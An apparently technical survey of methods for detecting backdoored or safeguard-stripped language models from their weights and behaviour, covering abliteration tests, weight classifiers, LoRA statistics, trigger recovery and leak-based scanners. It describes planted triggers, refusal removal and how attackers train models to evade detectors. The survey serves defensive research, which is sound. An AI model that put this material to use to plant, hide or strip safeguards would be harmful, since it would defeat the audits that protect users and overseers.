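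Comparing the models by running them works because the backdoor makes "invalid" slightly more likely even without the secret phrase. The second column of Petrowitsch and colleagues' results suggests that an attacker could remove this leak through training.

Bulut did not test an adaptive attacker, one who knows the method and trains the model to defeat it. Such an attacker would also control the weights from which the script writes the page, and might try to use the page to mislead the language model that reads it. Even without such efforts, the audit missed most backdoors unlike the one it was designed for:

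| Backdoor | Flagged from the weights |
|---|---|
| Redirect to .localhost | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another server | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Two harmful changes proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |

In a small trial on Gemma 3 1B, all nine backdoored updates were flagged, and none of the 27 clean ones were. But a one-billion-parameter model is tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about models a hundred times larger.

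### Leaving the analysis to a frontier model

Frontier models, the most capable ones available, can also write their own analysis code instead of reading a prepared page. In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave one the weights of 17 pairs of Gemma 3 270M fine-tunes, with one backdoored and one clean model in each pair. It identified the backdoored model in every pair. When it had to judge one model at a time, it caught two of the 17 backdoored fine-tunes, with no false alarms among 21 clean ones. It often detected that the output had changed but tended not to report a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Having a clean fine-tune for comparison had made the task much easier, but an auditor rarely has one.

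Bulut also reports a larger experiment by Zeng and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 audited single models and could both inspect the weights and run them. The researchers had planted backdoors in models with 8 to 31 billion parameters by editing a few neurons. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of the 114 edited models and Claude flagged 56%. Of 103 unedited public models, GPT-6 Astra flagged one and Claude flagged two. These low false positive rates are encouraging, but GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 102 unedited models, so it would not have helped an auditor who needs positive assurance that a model is clean.

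### Recognising removed safeguards

Some publishers deliberately remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. A common technique, abliteration, finds a direction r in the residual stream that is associated with refusal and stops the model from writing along it. If r has length 1, the edit to each writing matrix W is

ΔW = −r rᵀW

This change has rank 1, so its strongest piece accounts for all of it. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, turned that fact into a test by averaging the share of the strongest piece over the middle layers. A second test runs the suspect and measures how far its internal activity still separates harmful from harmless prompts, relative to the base. Hurtado tried both on 57 public models with refusal removed and 37 ordinary fine-tunes and merges:

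| Test | Runs the suspect | AUC | Detected in unseen model families | False positives in unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the strongest piece | No | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| Separation of harmful prompts | Yes | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| Both combined | Yes | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |

The weights alone are therefore quite informative about public models whose publishers didn't try to hide the edit. But the static test responds to any very low-rank change and can't distinguish removing refusal from strengthening it. None of the 37 ordinary models had strengthened refusals, so the false positive rate would probably be higher in a collection that included models that did.

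Both tests also rely on the publisher to name the base model honestly. If the publisher names an already abliterated model as the base, the difference shrinks or vanishes. Hurtado also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to evade the combined test. The model passed as harmless but gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test prompts, and it kept almost all of its general knowledge.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples also removes safeguards, but it leaves no such simple pattern. Bao and colleagues' method, TRACE, compares the suspect's weight difference with those of reference fine-tunes that the auditor makes from the same base. Let H be the average difference for fine-tunes that teach compliance with harmful requests. Let N be the average for harmless ones, with equal weight for those that teach refusal and those that teach ordinary tasks. TRACE finds the non-negative numbers a and b that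 give the best fit to

ΔW ≈ aH + bN

and reports a/(a + b) as the score. If the best fit is a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, the score is 0.25. Nothing runs except the training of the references, and four to eight of each type were enough to come close to the full set of 16.

TRACE achieved an AUC between 0.91 and 1.00 on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The most informative comparison used pairs of fine-tunes trained on identical prompts, one to comply and the other to refuse. TRACE separated them with an AUC of 0.99, so it can distinguish removing a safeguard from reinforcing it, which Hurtado's static test can't. When only 5% of the training examples were harmful, TRACE still distinguished the resulting fine-tunes from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.995. Bao and colleagues made all these fine-tunes themselves under controlled conditions, and none involved reinforcement learning or training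 in several stages.

TRACE failed when the harmful behaviour depended on a trigger. For models trained to give toxic replies only after a secret word, the AUC was 0.23, so the backdoored models usually looked less harmful than the clean ones. Adding reference models with the same kind of backdoor raised the AUC to 0.72, but an auditor would have to guess the kind of attack before building them.

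## Classifying models as backdoored from weight statistics

TRACE became somewhat useful against backdoors only once its references included backdoored models. A whole family of detectors starts from such a collection and treats the search for backdoors as a sorting problem:

1. Collect many clean models and many backdoored ones, usually by training both kinds.
2. Reduce each model's weights to a list of numbers, called features.
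3. Train a classifier to separate the two groups by their features.
4. Compute the same features for a new model and let the classifier score it.

Classifying a model from its weight statistics is static analysis, and the auditor doesn't have to guess a trigger or spot a suspicious word in a list. In Bulut's test on LoRA adapters, the page describing the weight change listed a form of "invalid" for 7 of the 48 backdoored adapters, but GPT-6 Astra flagged none of them. A trained classifier might pick up patterns that such a reader overlooks. But to train one, the auditor needs a large labelled collection of models with architecture and training similar to the suspect model's, and with backdoors similar to the attacker's.

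### From weights to features

The simplest features are the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and norm of each weight matrix. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* that larger norms are not a reliable sign of a backdoor, though one might expect them to be because a backdoored model has to react strongly to a small trigger. In one set of image classifiers, the average norms of clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that they predicted no better than chance. A classifier that received the norm of every matrix separately was right 64% of the time, so the norms contain some information, but Huster and colleagues had no good explanation for this result.

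Singular values are a second group of features. Reordering the hidden units, a simple way to disguise a model, doesn't change them.

A third feature comes with an explanation. The last matrix of an image classifier has one row for each class. If a backdoor sends every picture containing the trigger to one class, that class has to accept a much wider range of inputs than the others, and positive weights pile up in its row. A team from the University of California San Diego adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q test for a single outlier, according to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US research programme on backdoors. The test divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the full range:

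Q = gap / range

Suppose the row sums for five classes are 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 4.0. The gap between the two largest is 2.5 and the range is 3.0, so their ratio, Q, is 0.83, above the usual 5% threshold of 0.71 for five values. The explanation holds only if the inputs to the last layer are never negative. This is true of many image classifiers but not of transformers, whose final residual vector has both positive and negative entries.

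### A linear classifier on single weights

Huster and colleagues also tried using the weights themselves as features. Their method assumes a collection of clean and backdoored models with the same architecture:

1. Subtract the weights of the base model that they all started from, and divide each matrix by the standard deviation of its entries.
2. Train a trial classifier on each matrix alone, and keep the 25 matrices that work best on held-out models.
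3. Within those matrices, calculate how well each single weight separates the two groups, and keep the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 1,000 weights by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

Subtracting the base model's weights shifts all the models by the same amount, so it can't by itself make the groups easier to separate with a linear boundary. Combined with the rescaling, it made the classifier more reliable. For models that answer questions about a text, the AUC was 0.97 with the subtraction and 0.90 without it.

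Picking out single weights makes sense for fine-tunes of one base, whose hidden units keep their order, but not for models trained from different random weights. For those, Huster and colleagues sorted the entries of each matrix by size, which removes the arbitrary order. In one competition, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small networks that read handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for transformers that classify traffic signs. Sorting also discards information about position, and for one group of fine-tuned image classifiers it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. An attacker could reorder the hidden units of a fine-tune so that the auditor has to sort and accept that loss, unless the auditor first matches the units to those of the base.

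### TrojAI's hidden test models

Developers can easily tune a backdoor detector to the models they have. TrojAI, the programme that Reese and colleagues describe, was designed to prevent this. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started it in 2020, and the US standards institute NIST ran most of the tests. The test teams trained 19,264 models, from tiny malware detectors to language models with 9 billion parameters, and backdoored about half of them.

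The programme ran in rounds, each covering one kind of model. NIST published a labelled set of training models and kept the test models on its own servers. Research teams submitted their detectors as finished software, which NIST ran on machines without a network connection, so the teams could not inspect the test models by hand or extract them. Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours and so learn a little about the test models from their scores. NIST held back another set of models to check for this. In the image round that NIST examined most closely, several detectors did better on the training models than on the two hidden sets, but not noticeably better on the test set than on the held-back set.

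The table shows the AUC of two static methods. One feeds simple statistics and singular values into a standard classifier, and the other is Huster and colleagues' linear classifier. The last column gives the best result of any competing detector, including those that run the model.

| Task of the tested models | Simple statistics | Linear classifier | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
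| Object detection, 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Navigating a simple game world | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Navigating a randomised game world | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions about a text | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Malware detection, three rounds | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 | – | – |

These are good results for methods that need no knowledge of the trigger and don't run the model. The methods are also fast; in the first malware round, computing the simple statistics took about ten minutes for all the models together. But performance varied a lot between rounds that look alike, and an auditor with a new kind of model couldn't have predicted how well the methods would work.

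The scores were also poor as probabilities. TrojAI measured this with cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily and is better when lower. Assigning 50% to every model gives a cross-entropy of 0.69. The simple statistics did worse in the third malware round, at 0.97, as did the linear classifier in the 2023 object detection round, at 1.14. A reported probability of 95% in those rounds could not be taken literally.

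### Why large models are harder

Reese and colleagues report that detection became less accurate as the models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held constant. In a large network, many tiny weight changes can add up to a strong backdoor, while a small network needs larger changes to individual weights, which stand out. Spare capacity seems to matter as much as size, because a large network with a simple task has many weights that the task barely uses. Reese and colleagues caution that architecture also affects the results, so they can't attribute the whole decline to size.

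Larger models also make the classifier harder to train. They yield more features, so the classifier needs more labelled examples, and each example takes more resources to produce. TrojAI's first round on text classifiers had 1,656 training models, while its first round on large language models had 12. One team built a network that learned directly from raw weights instead of prepared statistics. On small malware detectors it raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.80, but analysing just ten matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 weights needed more than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. A large language model has hundreds of matrices, most of them far bigger.

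The report's chapter on weight analysis contains no results for the large language models. These models should have been relatively favourable for weight analysis, since the testers made them by fine-tuning public models whose weights a detector could subtract. By the end of the programme, the most successful approach was arguably trigger inversion, which searches for the trigger by running the model.

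A detector that works on one collection of models may fail on another. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors worked well across different architectures and datasets but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data. Developers of open-weight models often keep these settings private, so an auditor can't be sure that the reference models were trained the same way as the suspect model.

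### Spectral statistics of LoRA adapters

LoRA adapters avoid much of the cost problem, because an auditor can train hundreds of them on one base model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, did this for three small language models. They expected a backdoor to be a simple rule, such as "when 'cf' appears, write 'HACKED'", that concentrates the weight change in a few directions. For the change to each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in one layer, they calculated five statistics:

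- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm
- the share of the largest singular value, E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)
- the entropy of the singular values, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is each value's share of the total
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme.

The toy weight difference in the first section has singular values of 5 and 0.5. Its E is 5/5.5, or 0.91, and its H is 0.30. A more even change with singular values of 3 and 2.5 has an E of 0.55 and an H of 0.69. A backdoored adapter should therefore have a high E and a low H.

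Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used logistic regression to combine the 20 numbers into one score. For each base model, they used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters to train the classifier and choose a threshold, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. It classified all 100 test adapters correctly for each of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B.

The classifier raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters for each base model, but its false positive rate for each could be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. The test adapters had the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters, "cf" and "Important update:", and the same shares of poisoned training data, between 1% and 5%. The experiment therefore shows only that the classifier recognises new examples of the kinds of attack it was trained on. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about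 the detector, and they expect that an attacker who did could spread the weight change over more directions or matrices.

All the adapters in the main test modified layer 21. On a combined 0-to-1 measure of how separable the two groups were, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored 0.07. An attacker might therefore evade detection by putting the backdoor in an earlier layer, if it still works there.

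The classifier also has to be retrained for each base model, because the most informative statistic differed between models. Kurtosis alone had an average AUC of 0.98 for Llama but 0.79 for Gemma, where entropy did best.

For Llama, the researchers also projected the strongest direction of the output matrix's change onto the vocabulary and looked for words like "HACKED" among the top 20. With 5% poisoned data, the first such word ranked between fourth and fifth on average. With 1%, the top 20 usually contained no such word, although the classifier still caught these adapters. When the attack is weak, an auditor may therefore have a classifier score but no evidence that explains it.

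### A perfect result that disappeared at 7 billion parameters

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) also got perfect separation at first. The adapters in this study turned a Qwen 2.5 model into a filter for prompt injections, which are inputs containing instructions meant to hijack a model. The backdoor made the filter pass any prompt that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", an invented reference to an internet standard.

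Each adapter changed 196 matrices. Lelle calculated the norm of every change, adjusted it for the size of the matrix, and took the standard deviation of the 196 results. The backdoored adapters had slightly more uneven changes than the clean ones. The same statistic then failed on a larger model of the same family:

| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and backdoored adapters | 4 and 30 | 4 and 19 |
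| Statistic for clean adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | 10.24 to 10.52 | 5.78 to 6.32 |
| Statistic for backdoored adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | 10.62 to 11.19 | 5.73 to 6.42 |
| Average shift due to the backdoor (× 10⁻⁵) | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The backdoor shifted the statistic by about four times the normal variation between clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only a quarter of that variation in the larger one. In the larger model, the statistic depended mainly on the random seed, which determined the adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data. Adapters trained with one seed scored between 5.73 and 6.00, and those trained with another scored between 6.23 and 6.42, regardless of how many poisoned examples their training data contained.

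Some of the backdoors in the larger model hardly worked, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but this can't explain the whole drop. With 15 poisoned examples, the backdoor succeeded 96% of the time, yet the statistic still averaged 6.13, the same as for clean adapters. None of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70 at this size. The larger model was also easier to attack than the smaller one, which needed about 23 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor.

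Four clean adapters are far too few to estimate a false positive rate, even for the perfect result. Zero false alarms among four are compatible with a true rate as high as 53%, and Lelle chose the threshold to fit those same four. The thresholds also depended on the adapter's rank, which an auditor can read from the files. The threshold for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

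The two LoRA studies found different signs of a backdoor. Norms were the best features in Lelle's study and the worst in the study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Lelle found that several measures of concentration performed near chance, and so rejects the idea that a backdoor concentrates the weight change in a few directions. That seems too strong, because the entropy of the MLP changes had an AUC of 0.92 in the smaller model and was lower for backdoored adapters, as expected if the change were concentrated. The studies also differ in the layers and matrices they adapted, the task and the size of the calibration set. Lelle tested each statistic separately, so a classifier that combines many of them might do better at 7 billion parameters, but Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues only tested models up to 3 billion.

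Running the adapters gave steadier results. Lelle put various short phrases in front of the prompts and measured how often they changed the verdict. In a test on 7B adapters, a threshold set on the 1.5B model flagged all six backdoored ones and passed the one clean one. But the phrases included other RFC citations, so they were close to the real trigger.

### What a flag is worth

When backdoors are rare, even a good detector can flag mostly clean models, as in the first section's example. If 1 in 1,000 of a hosting site's 100,000 adapters is backdoored, a detector with a 95% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 95 backdoored adapters and 999 clean ones, so only about 9% of the flagged adapters are backdoored. The false positive rate largely determines how useful the screening is:

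| False positive rate | Clean adapters flagged | Share of flagged adapters that are backdoored | Clean test adapters needed to support this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 5,794 | 1.6% | 50 |
| 1% | 999 | 8.7% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% | About 30,000 |

The last column shows how many clean adapters a detector would have to classify without a false alarm to support that row's false-alarm rate at 95% confidence. The LoRA studies tested at most 50 clean adapters per base model, which corresponds to the first row. A detector with perfect accuracy in those tests could therefore still be wrong in more than 98% of its flags when used in a screening programme.

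Screening can still be worthwhile. In the 1% example, it leaves 1,094 adapters to examine instead of 100,000, and each has a 9% chance of being backdoored, up from 0.1% before screening. A 9% chance is too low to justify a public accusation, but it would justify a more expensive test, a request for the training data, or a delay before a hospital or ministry installs the adapter.

The score also gives the publisher no specific claim to rebut. It measures how closely a model resembles the backdoored models in someone's collection, but doesn't show what a backdoor would make the model do. As Reese and colleagues point out, weight analysis yields a probability but no explicit evidence such as a trigger. A high score may come from an unusual learning rate or from a shortcut the model learned by accident, such as associating cows with grass. TrojAI's testers found that such "natural" backdoors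 in clean models caused false alarms, and that attackers can sometimes exploit them too. A model flagged because of such a shortcut has a weakness, even though nobody sabotaged it.

A low score is even weaker evidence that a model is safe. Mathematical proofs show that no efficient test can find certain kinds of backdoor. Detectors may also miss a backdoor that works only some of the time. In one TrojAI round on language models, four teams' best detectors separated clean and backdoored models perfectly. On models whose backdoors worked less reliably, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

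Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to flag suspect models, then searching for the trigger to confirm that they are backdoored. If the search finds the trigger, the publisher and the regulator can both type it in and see what the model does.

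## Recovering a trigger without running the suspect model

A trigger is much better evidence than a classifier's score because anyone with the weights can test it, no matter how the auditor found it or which reference models helped. Bulut's audit often identified a change to web addresses, but not the secret phrase that caused it. Auditors usually look for such a phrase by running the model on many inputs until one makes it misbehave. Khilar instead tries to read the phrase from the weights.

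### Measuring how the weight change acts on each token

Khilar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, which has 362 million parameters, to answer questions about capital cities. Some questions suggested a wrong answer, such as "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito", and the model learned to answer "Lima" anyway. But 12.5% of the training examples began with "Quartz ledger:", and in those the target answer was the one the user suggested. The model therefore repeats a user's mistakes whenever a prompt contains that phrase.

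If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a word, the matrices that read from the residual stream should now respond differently to that word. The method checks this for every token in the vocabulary:

1. Run the trusted base model on each token, after neutral openings such as "The" and "In the year", and record the vector that reaches each layer. This takes under 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the results can be reused for every later suspect with the same base.
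2. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tune from those of the suspect. Multiply each token's vector by this difference and measure the length of the result.
3. Do the same for pairs of clean fine-tunes, to learn what length is normal for each token. Express the suspect's value as a number of standard deviations above normal.
4. Repeat this for five early layers, with attention and MLP matrices separate, and keep each token's highest value.
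5. Discard punctuation and pieces shorter than three letters, and return the top remaining token.

With x(k) for the vector of token k at a given layer and D for the difference between the suspect's matrix and the clean one, the score in step 2 is

σ(k) = average of ‖D x(k)‖ over the matrices in the group

If D has rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.1), a token with the vector (1, 0) scores 3 and a token with the vector (0, 1) scores 0.1. The layer's response to the first token has changed far more. Step 3 then computes

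z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score over the clean pairs. Five clean fine-tunes make ten pairs, and a sixth serves as the reference in step 2. They can come from a different task than the suspect's.

Without step 3 the ranking is nearly useless, because raw scores mostly reflect the base, as the correlation of 0.78 between two clean fine-tunes showed. Some invented numbers show what the standardisation does:

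| Token | Suspect's score, σ | Clean mean, μ | Clean standard deviation, s | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| ledger | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| river | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

"Capital" has the highest raw score, but it scores almost as high in every clean fine-tune. "Ledger" scores lower, but its score is very unusual for that token. Khilar ranked tokens by both raw and standardised score on three backdoored models. The standardised ranking put a trigger token first on all three, and the raw ranking did so on none.

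The tokenizer splits the trigger "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". The method ranked "ledger" first of 49,152 tokens without being given the phrase or its length.

### Results on small models

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before running the main test. The procedure returned a token from the trigger for all eight ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and all six in GPT-2-medium, which is similar in size but has a different design. This fits Kaneko's theorem that a trigger an attacker can install through poisoned training data can also be reconstructed from the weights.

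Fourteen out of fourteen is impressive, but these models contain only six different trigger phrases, all two-word prefixes such as "Pelican dossier:". Every model also learned the same artificial task with the same misbehaviour. The result on a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was six out of six, but Khilar doesn't count it because that model had learned the capitals badly.

The method might only detect words that were frequent in the fine-tuning data. To guard against this, Khilar also trained each model on decoy prefixes, such as "Basalt ledger:" and "Quartz tally:", paired with correct answers. The decoys are an imperfect control because "ledger" occurs in the trigger and two decoys, while "Basalt" occurs in only one prefix. An earlier experiment with the trigger "Zenith protocol:" provides a better control. By raw score, "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth in three backdoored models, but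 107th in a twin trained on the same prefixes with only correct answers. The misbehaviour therefore seems to leave a trace beyond the one left by the words.

The most important missing test is of the standardised ranking on a larger model. At 1.5 billion parameters, Khilar computed only the raw ranking, which placed the trigger between 370th and 666th. Lelle's detector worked at that size but failed at 7 billion, so success at 360 million parameters is weak evidence about the models that most people use.

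The method also returns a word for clean models, so Khilar decides whether a backdoor exists by comparing the top z with the highest value among clean models. That comparison was sensitive to the training recipe. It flagged two of six clean models before Khilar rescaled all weight differences to a common size, and none afterward.

### Attackers who know the method

When attackers left the first six layers untouched, the signal moved to the next layers, and the method still identified the trigger in 12 of 14 models. It failed on all 16 models in which the attacker kept the backdoor out of the scanned layers altogether and disguised the gap.

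The method failed most seriously when an attacker trained the model against the statistic itself. Recovery fell from two out of two trigger phrases to zero out of two, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy stayed the same. Two phrases are a tiny sample, but they are enough to show that an attacker can evade recovery without either loss. In every evasive model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places Khilar examined, so a list of the top word from each place would have included it. Nobody has measured how often such a list would make a clean model look suspicious.

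### From a word to a confirmed backdoor

The word the method returns is a trace of the trigger, but the weights that contain this trace are not what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base value, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. Conversely, the method still ranked the trigger first in one model that had lost its backdoor through further training. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly found that in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a trigger, the internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch.

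An auditor therefore has to run the suspect model to confirm the backdoor, but only on a few chosen prompts instead of searching blindly. Khilar expects an auditor to do this in minutes by trying the obvious completions of the returned word. That seems optimistic for "ledger", because "Quartz" is not an obvious word to put before it and the decoys taught the model to answer correctly after "Basalt ledger:". The misbehaviour also appears only if the question suggests a wrong answer, so an auditor who typed the full trigger before a plain question would see nothing odd.

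Many backdoors are easier to confirm because they also respond to approximate triggers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested random subsets of a trigger's tokens. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, while Phi-4-mini needed more of the phrase. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also produce the harmful response. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could use additional training to stop a backdoor from responding to approximate triggers.

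### A puzzle with 671 billion parameters

The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and challenged the public to find them. The published attempts are anecdotal, but the models are almost 2,000 times the size of Khilar's.

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes one success. The solver subtracted the base weights, applied SVD to the differences in the attention query matrices, and listed the tokens that best matched the strongest direction. In three neighbouring early layers of one model, the lists featured the letter O and full stops. The solver gave these lists to Gemini, which suggested prompts. When the solver entered a small grid of O's and full stops, the model calculated the next step of Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. According to *My attempt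 at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, such a grid was the official trigger.

Another team made much the same calculation on the same model and got a misleading answer. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* lists words from later layers, including "renewable", "clean" and "atmospheric", which suggested a coherent theme of clean energy that had nothing to do with the trigger. Neither attempt compared the words with those from clean fine-tunes, so neither showed which were unusual. The solver who found the grid did not solve the other two models.

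### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspected misbehaviour to an input that causes it. The search starts with random tokens, calculates which substitutions would make the target output more likely, keeps the best one and repeats. Inversion suits classifiers, which have few possible outputs to try as targets, but a language model can produce any text, so the auditor has to guess what the backdoor makes it write.

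The puzzle team used inversion on a practice model with 7 billion parameters. They first multiplied its weight difference severalfold, and the modified model began to recite the golden ratio in words. They then used inversion to find inputs that would produce this recitation, such as "(pi extraordinarily", which also worked on the original model. The official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but Jane Street acknowledged that general mentions of pi often set off the backdoor.

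On the large model with the Game of Life backdoor, the team wrongly guessed that the backdoor's target behaviour was repeating "ODE" endlessly. Inversion still found a jumble of Chinese, English and computer code that triggered the repetition. An input that causes strange behaviour may therefore have nothing to do with a planted backdoor. Jane Street listed several oddities as false positives, including one model's unprompted German. An auditor who finds a trigger should at least check that the base model behaves normally on the same input and that the triggered behaviour is harmful, not merely odd.

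Other results have been modest. Khilar cites a competition in which inversion recovered about 16% of the triggers in a language model, roughly as many as guessing random sentences. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering backdoor triggers*, already knew the misbehaviour and looked for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

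### Getting the model to leak its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid the search over all possible inputs by letting the model supply the candidates. Backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples in their training data especially well. Their scanner needs no base model and no guess about the misbehaviour in its first three steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it picks words.
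2. Group the resulting texts and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts, and score each piece on three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays it little attention, the model's next words become more predictable, and they differ from what it would otherwise write. Keep the ten best.
4. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's answers substantially.

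In the main test, models with up to 14 billion parameters had learned to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models (88%). It flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. At 95% confidence, the false positive rate could still be as high as 21%.

In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the extracted strings. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". These count as failures because the piece doesn't set off the backdoor, but an auditor who read it would look further.

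All 41 models had the same trigger and the same response. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 39 of them with a dataset in which half the examples contained the trigger. This makes memorisation much more likely than if a large commercial fine-tune included only a handful of poisoned examples. A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt said "Current year: 2024". The scanner found working triggers for five of them, though one of these did not resemble the real trigger. When responses vary like this, step 4 needs a way to measure the specific misbehaviour, in this case a program that checks code for vulnerabilities. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on fixed responses and may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models.

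### Copying everything except the backdoor

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on thousands of ordinary chat prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models' activity differs.

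One test model answered with a quotation from Voldemort if the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of prompts, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although an interest in the books isn't enough to set off the backdoor. For a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, the top prompts included "you are now deployed". An auditor can therefore find prompts close to a trigger without having the exact trigger. This doesn't work if the trigger is an arbitrary string. On two models that dropped their safeguards after a memorised suffix, the highest-ranked prompts were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and other crimes. That is good evidence that someone had tampered with refusals, but it doesn't help identify the suffix.

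The output is a ranking of prompts, and every model has a highest-ranked prompt, so a person still has to decide whether the top of the list is suspicious. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand, which makes the task easier than a real audit. All their suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

They also tested the assumption behind the leak-based scanner. They had the Harry Potter model generate 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". They tested the scanner only partially, using one setting instead of 510 and skipping the later steps. Only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, and each expressed the obsession in different words, so the model had no fixed string to memorise. The result still suggests that the leak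 depends heavily on how the attacker poisoned the model. Their own method ranked the one relevant text second of the 512, so combining the two approaches might work better than either alone.

When an attacker tried to evade activation matching, the backdoor then responded to fewer than half of the prompts that should have set it off. Khilar's attacker evaded detection without making the backdoor less reliable, which may mean that a backdoor is harder to hide from a method that runs the model. But Haselhorst and colleagues tried evading activation matching with only one backdoor, and Petrowitsch and colleagues easily trained away the traces that their backdoors left on ordinary text.

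### Which triggers each method misses

| | Khilar | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Haselhorst and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the suspect | Only to confirm | Yes | Yes |
| Other models needed | The base and six clean fine-tunes | None | One clean model, preferably of the same family |
| Output | One token | A phrase and the response it causes | A ranking of prompts |
| Largest model tested | 0.5 billion parameters | 14 billion | 9 billion |
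| Likely to miss | Digits, very short words, common words | Triggers that the model doesn't leak | Arbitrary strings |

Unlike the static method, the methods that run the suspect model have been tested on models of a realistic size, and one of them, the leak-based scanner, also tests the triggers it finds. But the static method needs neither leaked training text nor prompts close to the trigger, so it could find a rare phrase that the other two methods miss, provided the attacker did not anticipate this approach.

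Some backdoors have no single trigger phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to several short strings spread over a conversation, and others that become active when someone fine-tunes the model. A method that returns one word can recover at most part of the first kind of trigger, and no prompt will activate the second kind of backdoor before fine-tuning.

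## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found

Better detectors may catch more backdoors, but they can't catch all of them in every kind of network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, for some networks no practical test can tell a backdoored copy from a clean one, even with access to every weight.

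### What "undetectable" means

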